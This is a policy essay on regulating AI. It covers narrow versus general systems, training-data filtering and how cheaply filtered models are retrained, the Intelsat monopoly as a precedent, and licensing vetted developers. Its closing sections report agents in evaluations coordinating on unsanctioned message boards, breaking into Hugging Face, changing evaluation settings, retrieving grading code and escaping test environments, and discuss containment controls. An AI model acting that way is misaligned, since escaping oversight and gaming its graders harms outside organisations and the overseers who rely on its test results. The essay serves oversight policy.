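
### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting with little oversight), high generality (handling many kinds of task, including new ones) and high intelligence (doing mental work well), all at or above the level of top human experts. A narrow system lacks generality. Its developers train it for one task or a small family of tasks and must retrain it for anything else. A chess program may find moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess. Aguirre also classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as narrow.

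In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on policy, Aguirre proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for systems that combine all three properties. Systems that lack one of them could qualify for ordinary liability. He gives three examples:

- A personal assistant of limited ability is general and autonomous but weak.
- A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and existing vehicle rules would still apply to it.
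- A highly capable general system that mostly answers questions is passive.

The driving system, the assistant and the passive system would all escape the heaviest liability, but only the driving system would qualify for a narrow-first opening. The other two are also less stable. The assistant would grow stronger as methods improved, and users could make the passive system active by connecting it to software that lets it run programs and browse the internet. Turning the driving system into a general one would probably take far more work.

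Aguirre would also cap the computation that goes into any model's output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers of narrow systems would face less liability, but the cap would still apply to them.

### How a regulator could test narrowness

When American officials relaxed encryption rules for banks and health organizations, they could check who the customer was. Knowing who legally owns an AI system reveals little about what it can do, so an authority would have to examine the system itself.

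A test of whether a system is narrow could start with its training data, which inspectors can check before training begins. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot hold a conversation, but one trained on ordinary text learns many skills because predicting text well requires them. A language model trained on medical journals might therefore still be a general system. Even traces of other material can teach a model new skills. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from small amounts of French in English documents.

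Examiners could test whether a finished system is narrow by giving it problems from outside its domain. Success would expose a disguised general model, but failure would be weaker evidence that the system is narrow, since GPT-4 developed abilities that its trainers had not predicted. Limiting a system's inputs and outputs is more dependable. A system that accepts only scans and returns only diagnoses from a fixed list has no way to output a computer virus, so examiners don't need to test whether it can write one.

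A self-driving car can act alone but is still a narrow system, so the ability to act alone is a poor test of narrowness. It is more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system.

How easily a narrow system can be retrained matters most when its developer publishes the weights. Examiners could train the system on unrelated work, such as programming, and compare how much data it needs with how much an untrained model of the same size needs. A narrow system should have little advantage. Marosi and Antal (2026) made a similar comparison in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models without teaching them how to respond to check, then taught some the real rule and others a scrambled rule of equal difficulty. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so much of the models' advantage came from what they already knew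 about chess. An authority could use the same control to distinguish relevant knowledge from the general benefit of earlier training.

### Whether narrow systems are safe

Some narrow AI systems are dangerous because of what they specialise in. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws would count as narrow by any test. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A blanket exemption for narrow AI would cover such tools, so an authority should list the domains it is opening.

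Biology is the hardest domain to place on that list. Biological design models learn patterns in proteins or genomes and help scientists design new ones, which could include the genomes of more dangerous viruses. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for others to retrain cheaply.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

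Even a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would miss some capable models. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would not require approval for a run of that size.

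The usual safeguard is to leave viruses out of the training data, as the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open did to varying degrees. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by training ESM-2 models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on mutations in viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much on other mutations. The filter therefore weakened the skill it was meant to weaken and did little other damage.

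The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, restoring its performance took at most about $80 of computing time and less than half of one per cent of the original training compute. No practical compute limit would catch this retraining, so an authority that lets developers publish the weights of biological models should not rely on filtering. Hosted access would be safer, because the host could refuse to retrain a model on viral data. The experiment does not show that these models make an attack easy, since they only predict mutations, and making a virus also takes laboratory skill and materials.

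### How much narrow systems can deliver

AlphaFold is the best evidence for the second assumption. It gave biologists predicted structures for most known proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre argues that for nearly any well-defined task, developers can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to outperform a person. He believes "Tool AI" could transform medicine and science without AGI. But his definition of Tool AI includes general-purpose systems of about average human ability, under guaranteed control, so his claim is not only about narrow systems.

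Recent results in mathematics favour general models. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six, working from the problems as written.

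By 2026 general models were contributing to research. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, explains the result. In November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

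Narrow systems seem to do best when researchers have plenty of one kind of data and a clear measure of success, as they do for protein structure and weather. General models have an advantage when a problem draws on several fields or nobody knows in advance which method will work. Opening narrow systems first would withhold that advantage from outside developers, but the international developer could still run its general models on problems that outsiders submitted and publish the answers. How much the public lost would depend on how readily it did so.

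### A general model with one subject removed

As a middle course, developers have also tried leaving one dangerous subject out of a general model's training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

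Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement since K3. K3 was already good at hacking, since CAISI had found it better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in that field in June.

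An outside test suggests that Moonshot's cuts did little to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, came out in June. That lag is within the range AISI had estimated in July, before Moonshot made the cuts.

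Kimi probably kept so much hacking skill because it is good at programming in general. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding how the program works, and Kimi scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programmers, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2.

Marosi and Antal observed the same kind of substitution in chess. When a model had no training on how to respond to check, its preferred legal reply still matched the move played in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for a fully trained model and 30 per cent for random choice. The model without this training had learned which moves were good from the rest of the game, although it often proposed illegal ones.

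### What filtering experiments have found

Filtering works better when the removed subject depends on facts that appear nowhere else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Software first searched for suspicious terms, and in some versions a second program judged the documents it flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the missing material. That was over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

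That resistance looks weaker when measured in dollars, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run would cost about $50 for an attacker who already had the data and skill. An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

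Filtering training data more precisely removes more of the targeted skill. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left their largest model as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical words and phrases left it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The model filtered this way scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

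Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in the model's original training.

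### Whether partial separation buys enough time

Defenders of filtering reply that it only has to delay misuse, and that an authority could plan around a known delay. The evidence partly supports them. Marosi and Antal used small models to predict how far withholding data would set back larger ones, and their predictions were close. An authority could run similar trials before deciding which subjects to filter out. Many would-be attackers also lack the data or skill to retrain a model, even if the computing is cheap.

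But the same experiments show that the delay becomes easier to undo as models improve. When researchers restored the missing chess data, the models needed less than 1 per cent of the data a new model would have needed, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting the training steps that prepared them for the change. Models that had progressed further on everything else needed less. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models were instead harder to restore, so an authority should test each domain separately.

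The delay for Kimi was probably short. If Moonshot took about three months to gain the 57 points between K3 and the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, the 9.5 points it gave up correspond to about two weeks of progress. A calculation in log odds gives about three and a half weeks, because it accounts for scores tending to rise more slowly near the top of a test. Both figures assume that nobody retrains the model on the missing material.

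Filtering stays effective for much longer when a host keeps the weights, because users cannot retrain the model without the host's help. A filtered model can still use dangerous information in documents it is given, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this weakness. A provider could keep dangerous but useful knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A hospital studying a virus could then use the same general model as the public, but with access to the restricted material.

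## How Intelsat's satellite monopoly was opened to competitors

Until the 1980s, Intelsat, a body with more than 100 member countries, carried most international satellite communications. The United States then opened the market one service at a time, much as an AI authority might open narrow systems before general ones. American regulators first let private companies transmit television and link the offices of large firms, while telephone calls stayed with Intelsat. By 1997 the private companies could carry calls too.

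### What the members agreed

President Kennedy offered in 1961 to lead the building of a world satellite system, and Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States in it. Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* describes two stages: an interim agreement in 1964 and a final one in 1971, which 85 countries joined. The Forethought note that proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" copies this sequence. But Intelsat kept its special position under the final agreement, whose preamble, printed in the Tractatenblad's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1972), still aimed at a single global commercial system.

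Each country named a "signatory", usually its state telephone monopoly, to pay for the satellites and use them. Countries had one vote each in the Assembly of Parties, which set general policy. Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the business, depended on how much each signatory used the system. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell from a majority to about a quarter, according to the Cato Institute. Under MacAskill's design for AI, the American majority would not depend on use.

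Article XIV(d) of the 1971 Intelsat agreement required members to consult Intelsat before using a separate system for international public services, to ensure that the system would not cause it "significant economic harm". The clause was meant to stop rivals from taking the busiest routes and leaving Intelsat with the expensive ones. In *Communication Breakdown*, the fullest history of the case, Katkin (2005) describes the clause as a veto but doubts that Intelsat could have enforced it against a determined member.

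The agreement did not define "significant" harm. According to a 1985 order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, negotiators had chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". From 1977, to assess harm, Intelsat compared its projected costs and charges with and without the traffic a rival would take. It approved regional systems in Europe, South-East Asia and the Arab world, mostly because they would divert little traffic or serve places Intelsat could not serve economically.

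### The first licences

American companies pressed for a larger opening. Orion applied to the FCC in March 1983 to build a separate international system, and four more companies, including Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), had applied by the end of May 1984. According to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*, the Reagan administration asked the commission to hold the applications while it settled its own policy.

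On 28 November 1984, Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate systems were "required in the national interest" (Reagan, 1984). He also ordered officials to consult Intelsat about any system the FCC authorised. Two months later, Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. Of its 109 members, only the United States did not support the resolution. But Intelsat never used Article XIV(d) to block those systems.

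Intelsat's members had money at stake. *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a White House paper from the mid-1990s, includes an estimate that in 86 per cent of countries the same entity took part in Intelsat and controlled access to the local telephone network. A private company with an American licence could therefore still be unable to operate at the other end of its route. A law Congress passed in 1985, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2011), also required at least one foreign authority to approve a system's use before the United States would consult Intelsat about it.

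The FCC gave its first conditional authorisations on 25 July 1985. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*, describes the result as a two-tier market. The new companies could sell satellite capacity or lease it long-term for television and private networks, but customers could not connect it to any public switched network, which ruled out ordinary telephone calls, telex and most fax. This rule protected Intelsat's main income, since ordinary calls were forecast to account for 90 per cent of voice-grade circuits on the routes concerned in 1988.

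Enforcing the rule took many measures. Companies had to write the ban into every lease and sale. A customer that linked its satellite circuits to an office switchboard had to set the switchboard to block calls to the public network, and one of its officials had to file a sworn certificate with the FCC. Carriers that broke the rule could lose their authority to use the satellites, and other users could lose their service. Foreign telephone authorities had to enforce the ban at the other end of the circuits.

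The administration admitted that no such regime could be airtight. Quello (1985), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, worried that private systems would eventually reach the public network anyway, and they did, though mainly because the FCC later allowed it.

Gaps in the rule were tolerable because a violation would only have cost Intelsat some revenue. The FCC reasoned that Intelsat would suffer significant harm only if its expected long-run return fell below what an investor could earn without risk. According to the White House, Intelsat's return averaged 15.9 per cent a year from 1973 to 1991, so it could have lost a good deal of business before reaching that threshold. If the FCC had licensed one company too many, it could have seen the effect in Intelsat's accounts and tightened its rules.

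An AI authority would have less room for error. If it licensed a developer with poor security, someone could steal a dangerous model before any report showed a problem. It would also need a different test from the economic harm test, which measured losses to the incumbent, because an exclusive phase exists to protect everyone else. The international developer's income would matter only indirectly, for example if it funded safety research.

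The design of the first tier does carry over to frontier AI. The FCC admitted newcomers to the services where they could do the least damage by its chosen measure, and it put the limits into contracts and equipment as well as licences.

### From a ban to a cap to free entry

PanAmSat was the first American company to use the opening. Its founder, the Spanish-language television entrepreneur Rene Anselmo, invested $85 million of his own money, according to FlightGlobal. The company launched its first satellite in 1988 and concentrated on television between the United States and South America, a market that Intelsat did not then serve widely.

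Gleason told the Senate in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* (1997) that the telephone ban had encouraged the new companies to develop video and private business networks quickly. The first domains that an AI authority opened would probably attract investment in the same way, so it should choose domains that it would be content to see grow.

Regulators then replaced the ban with a cap on rival systems' traffic, and raised the cap over time. GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996) describes how Intelsat found that rival systems could carry more traffic without causing Intelsat significant harm, after which the administration revised its restrictions to match and the FCC relaxed its rules. In Finke's terms, the finding of no significant harm was a relaxation condition, and the parties applied it several times.

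The cap eventually stood at 8,000 circuits per satellite, each carrying 64 kilobits a second, enough for one uncompressed telephone call. A company that wanted to carry more had to go through a consultation with Intelsat and show that the extra traffic would do no harm. In 1985 the United States had opposed fixed numerical tests and argued for judging each system on its circumstances, but companies could plan more easily around a fixed number.

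The FCC still applied the limits in 1996, when it licensed a carrier to use circuits on separate systems only up to the number they allowed. That March, a rule in the Federal Register (1996) ended the distinction between American domestic satellites and separate international systems, so operators of either kind could offer both domestic and international service. The FCC had also set the remaining telephone limits to expire in January 1997. In another *Concurring Statement*, Quello objected that it had done so without inviting public comment. Intelsat's Assembly dropped the cap from its own consultations in April 1997.

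One likely reason Intelsat kept approving its competitors is that its own business was growing. Gleason gives its revenue as $706 million in 1994 and $911 million in 1996, a rise of 29 per cent.

The cap had also stopped protecting much, because telephone calls were moving to undersea fibre-optic cables, which avoided the delay and echo of a satellite link. The cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, according to GAO. By 1996 they carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites did between the United States and countries other than Canada and Mexico. Until 1988, American rules had guaranteed Intelsat some of the traffic of carriers that also invested in cables, but the government dropped those rules to make Intelsat compete.

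An international AI developer might be less accommodating if its exclusive right was still valuable and nobody outside had a substitute.

### Prices and poorer countries

Nobody has good figures for how much satellite competition lowered prices. GAO wanted to compare prices with costs, but most of the data were unavailable. Capacity certainly became cheaper. A 1965 transatlantic cable cost $365,000 per simultaneous call, the 1988 fibre-optic cable about $3,600, and a later one about $1,000.

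Little of this reached customers, because several companies added their own charges along the way. Gleason cites estimates by the economist Leonard Waverman for one telephone circuit in 1992:

| Stage | Price per year |
|---|---|
| Intelsat's own cost | $1,000 |
| Intelsat's charge to signatories | $3,300 |
| Comsat's charge to American carriers | $12,000 |
| American customers' payment | $37,512 |
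| European customers' payment | $73,428 |

Intelsat's charge made up less than 9 per cent of the American customer's bill. Even if a rival had offered the satellite link free, customers would have saved little unless the companies between Intelsat and the customer also faced competition. A similar problem could arise in AI if an authority licensed several developers but one company controlled the computing services through which people used their models.

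Poorer countries feared that competition would make their service worse. In 1997, 73 countries relied entirely on satellites for their connections abroad. Intelsat had to serve all areas without discrimination, and many people assumed that its busy routes paid for its quiet ones. Several studies, including one that Intelsat commissioned, failed to find such a subsidy. PanAmSat had also started with South America rather than the busy North Atlantic, although the telephone ban probably influenced that decision.

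Waverman argued that any benefit from Intelsat's pricing went to state telephone monopolies, which charged their citizens high prices. The White House paper concluded that direct aid would help poorer countries more than preserving a large Intelsat. That conclusion is reasonable on efficiency grounds, but relying on aid would have left those countries dependent on donors, whereas Intelsat's agreement gave them a legal claim to service.

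### Privatisation

By the late 1990s, both Intelsat and its competitors wanted Intelsat's status changed. Competitors complained that it paid no taxes, could not be sued and was partly owned by the authorities that decided whether rivals could enter their markets. Intelsat's managers complained that decisions required agreement among more than 140 members, and that Intelsat had to serve remote places its competitors could ignore. The FCC (2001) notes that Intelsat, then with 143 member governments, had already spun off some of its business as a separate company, New Skies.

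In 1999 Intelsat's Assembly decided to privatise the organisation. The State Department and some members of Congress thought an American law was now unnecessary and could backfire, but Congress passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000. The act barred Intelsat from expanding its services in the United States until it met detailed conditions, including giving up its immunities. If it missed the deadlines, it could also lose most of its existing American business. Under the U.S. Code's *Communications Competition and Privatization*, the FCC had to deny or revoke access to the American market unless it found that the privatisation would not harm competition.

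On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its signatories received shares. Congress had also required a public sale of shares to dilute the signatories' ownership, but it postponed the deadline twice and in October 2004 allowed a private sale instead. Investors bought the company for $5 billion in January 2005.

The act may have mattered less than its supporters hoped. In *Telecommunications*, testimony based on GAO's interviews with satellite companies and experts, Hecker (2005) reports that access to foreign markets had improved, mainly because of trade agreements and the general trend towards privatisation. Many of those interviewed thought the act had made little or no difference.

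To protect the countries that depended on Intelsat, its members kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to supervise the new company. The company signed contracts that guaranteed these countries service at prices no higher than before privatisation, and the obligation was meant to survive bankruptcy. Katkin found in 2005 that the company still served every country and that none was in danger of losing its connection. He noted that Congress could in theory order the company to cut off a country, since it was now subject to American law, but he thought this unlikely.

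ITSO has no satellites, so it depends on contracts and on governments to enforce them. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says that several of the orbital positions its members regard as their common heritage have been lost. In one case, the government responsible for registering a position asked to cancel the registration four days before stronger protections took effect. The satellite operator SES has since bought Intelsat, and ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) says that SES "should be strongly encouraged" to sign a cooperation agreement, as was done in the past. Members that want guaranteed access to an international AI developer's models should therefore secure it before any sale of the developer, in terms that bind later owners.

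### The return of a dominant company

The United States never restored the telephone caps, nor did Intelsat's members take back its satellites. By 1999, Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in the high orbit it used.

Mergers later undid some of this. In June 2006 the FCC let Intelsat buy PanAmSat, its first challenger. The commission expected little harm to competition, partly because customers negotiated their own contracts. It later also approved Intelsat's merger with SES, although the two companies distributed more than 95 per cent of the video programming that reached the United States over the C-band, an important set of frequencies. RCR Wireless News' *FCC approves SES-Intelsat merger* reports that the FCC considered fibre and other frequencies adequate substitutes, while critics replied that rural areas might not have fibre.

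Opening a market to new companies does not ensure that they stay independent. An AI authority that wanted several developers checking one another's work would need the power to block mergers between them, including purchases by the former monopolist.

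## Licensing a first group of vetted AI developers

An authority could let a few vetted developers work above the reserved capability line and keep everyone else below it. The FCC admitted Intelsat's first competitors with conditional licences, and the United States licensed private nuclear reactors under a 1954 act. Three proposals in the US Congress come closest to such a licence for AI. The conduct of AI companies during 2026 gives some idea of how well vetting would work.

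### What a licence could require

A developer would apply with a plan for a particular project. The authority could attach these conditions:

| Condition | What it would prevent | How the authority would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Application for each project | Work of unknown purpose or scale | Compare the plan with chip purchases, power contracts and staff interviews |
| Security | Theft of weights by outsiders or employees | Hire attackers to try to break in, before the licence and at random times afterwards |
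| Safety record | Entry of a developer that hides faults or ignores its own rules | Read internal logs and interview current and former staff in confidence |
| Ownership | Secret control by a state or rival, or one owner with two licences | Trace owners, lenders and large customers, and repeat this before any sale |
| Capped training | A jump beyond the level at which anyone has tested the safeguards | Meter the computing power that goes into each model |
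| Resident inspectors | Unreported changes between formal reviews | Rotate the inspectors and have a second team repeat some of their checks |
| Incident reports | Repetition of one licensee's failure by another | Compare reports with automatic logs and protect whistleblowers |
| Liability | Profit from risks that other people bear | Demand proof of insurance or reserves |
| Suspension | Continued work during an investigation | Hold shutdown drills without warning |

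Likely applicants already support several of these requirements. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would also require regular break-in tests and prompt incident reports. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds annual independent audits and protection of unreleased weights against insiders.

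Inspectors would have to measure training compute carefully to enforce the cap. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 chips about 90 days. A company with 320,000 chips, most of them serving customers, could finish the same run in nine days by switching them all to training. Counting chips would not reveal this, so inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing. The cap should also cover all the training that goes into a model. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into several permitted ones, much as buyers got around export controls on computers by linking small machines together.

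Liability is hard to write into a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint treats liability as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard. Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, so the table includes a requirement for insurance or reserves.

A suspension should cover a model's use inside the company as well as training and sales, because staff could otherwise keep using the model to build the next one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

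The licence must also say what happens if the authority misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the American testing agency CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Encryption exporters had a similar rule in 2000, when they could start selling after 30 days unless officials objected. Above the line, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, since a mistake there could be far worse. That would put pressure on the authority to hire enough people. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release.

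### Three American proposals

None of the three proposals is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in the powers of approval and inspection they would grant.

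| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Rule before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it | No binding federal safety standards |
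| Limits on the pace of development | None | CAISI could impose them | None |

The MONITOR Act has the most explicit licence, but it covers the release of a model. An exclusive phase restricts development, so an authority would need to act before release. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to this because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved or the resources used to develop them. Those resources could include computing power, which would allow a cap on training. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use the same clause to ban fully automated AI research.

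The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but the draft's weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. If METR's current trend continues, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

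The other two bills rely on private verifiers, who would themselves need oversight. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this post, although its holder would have to write the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. Government inspectors seem the better choice for a first group of licensed developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could test them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

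Some outside checking may start without action by Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The companies' proposed standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Hassabis wanted the body to test the most powerful systems before release, and to be funded mostly by the industry so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power.

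Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the heads of all three companies already wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about the government's role, and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to letting those laboratories write them. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies.

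Such critics could also cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the bill would let evaluators work without a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. OpenAI's blueprint would also leave the final decision with the developer, because it would deny CAISI any power to block a release.

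An industry body could still help write technical tests, since the companies know their systems best. It should not decide who gets a licence, because every new licensee would compete with the companies that fund it. The financial regulator that Hassabis used as his model answers to a government commission, and an AI body would need to answer to a similar authority.

### Vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview

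The largest trial of vetting so far was for access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

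The participants found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. Fasano and colleagues report 10,000 or more vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4 per cent of the reported flaws had a fix. Vetting can help ensure that a model's users are responsible, but it doesn't provide the people needed to fix the flaws they find.

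Glasswing provides little evidence about whether the same organisations could safely build such a model, because Anthropic kept the weights and could withdraw access. A licensed developer would hold its own weights and could change the model or remove its safeguards. An authority would see only what its inspectors and instruments recorded.

Anthropic also chose the participants itself. A private company may do that with its own product, but a public authority would need reasons that a rejected applicant could challenge. The same problem arises with a 2026 US executive order on advanced AI, which provides for "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists a project to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners.

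### Whether vetting predicts safe conduct

In June 2026 OpenAI would have looked like a strong applicant. In its blueprint, the company noted that frontier developers had accepted voluntary White House commitments and arranged for CAISI to test models before release. It also asked Congress to require incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections.

A month later, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed more interested in learning how the scoring worked than in stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*,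 five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI's openness was also in doubt. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Company officials learned of this and kept it quiet for weeks. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its own models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

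Two of the three companies behind the proposed standards body had models break out of their tests. This suggests that good policies on paper are a poor guide to what will happen inside a company, and that an authority should rely more on inspecting companies after admission than on their applications. Vetting may still be useful, since companies that would have failed it might have behaved worse.

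They also show that the wording of a reporting duty matters. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report serious incidents "involving deployed models", but a company could argue that an agent in an internal evaluation is not deployed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have made large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use. A licence should require a report of every escape, whether or not the developer has released the model.

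Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, describes an attempt by Representative Suhas Subramanyam to add rules on containment to that bill after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since adopted some of its own. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes controls that a licence could adopt:

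- OpenAI trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Inspectors could examine the network and try to reach the outside world from within it.
- Its strongest models continually test the containment. A licence should add human testers from outside the company, because a model might overlook or conceal the weakness it was supposed to find.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Inspectors could give such an order without warning and time the result.
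- The company prepares safety cases, which are arguments for a model's safety backed by evidence, and reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. Inspectors could attend the reviews and question the evidence.

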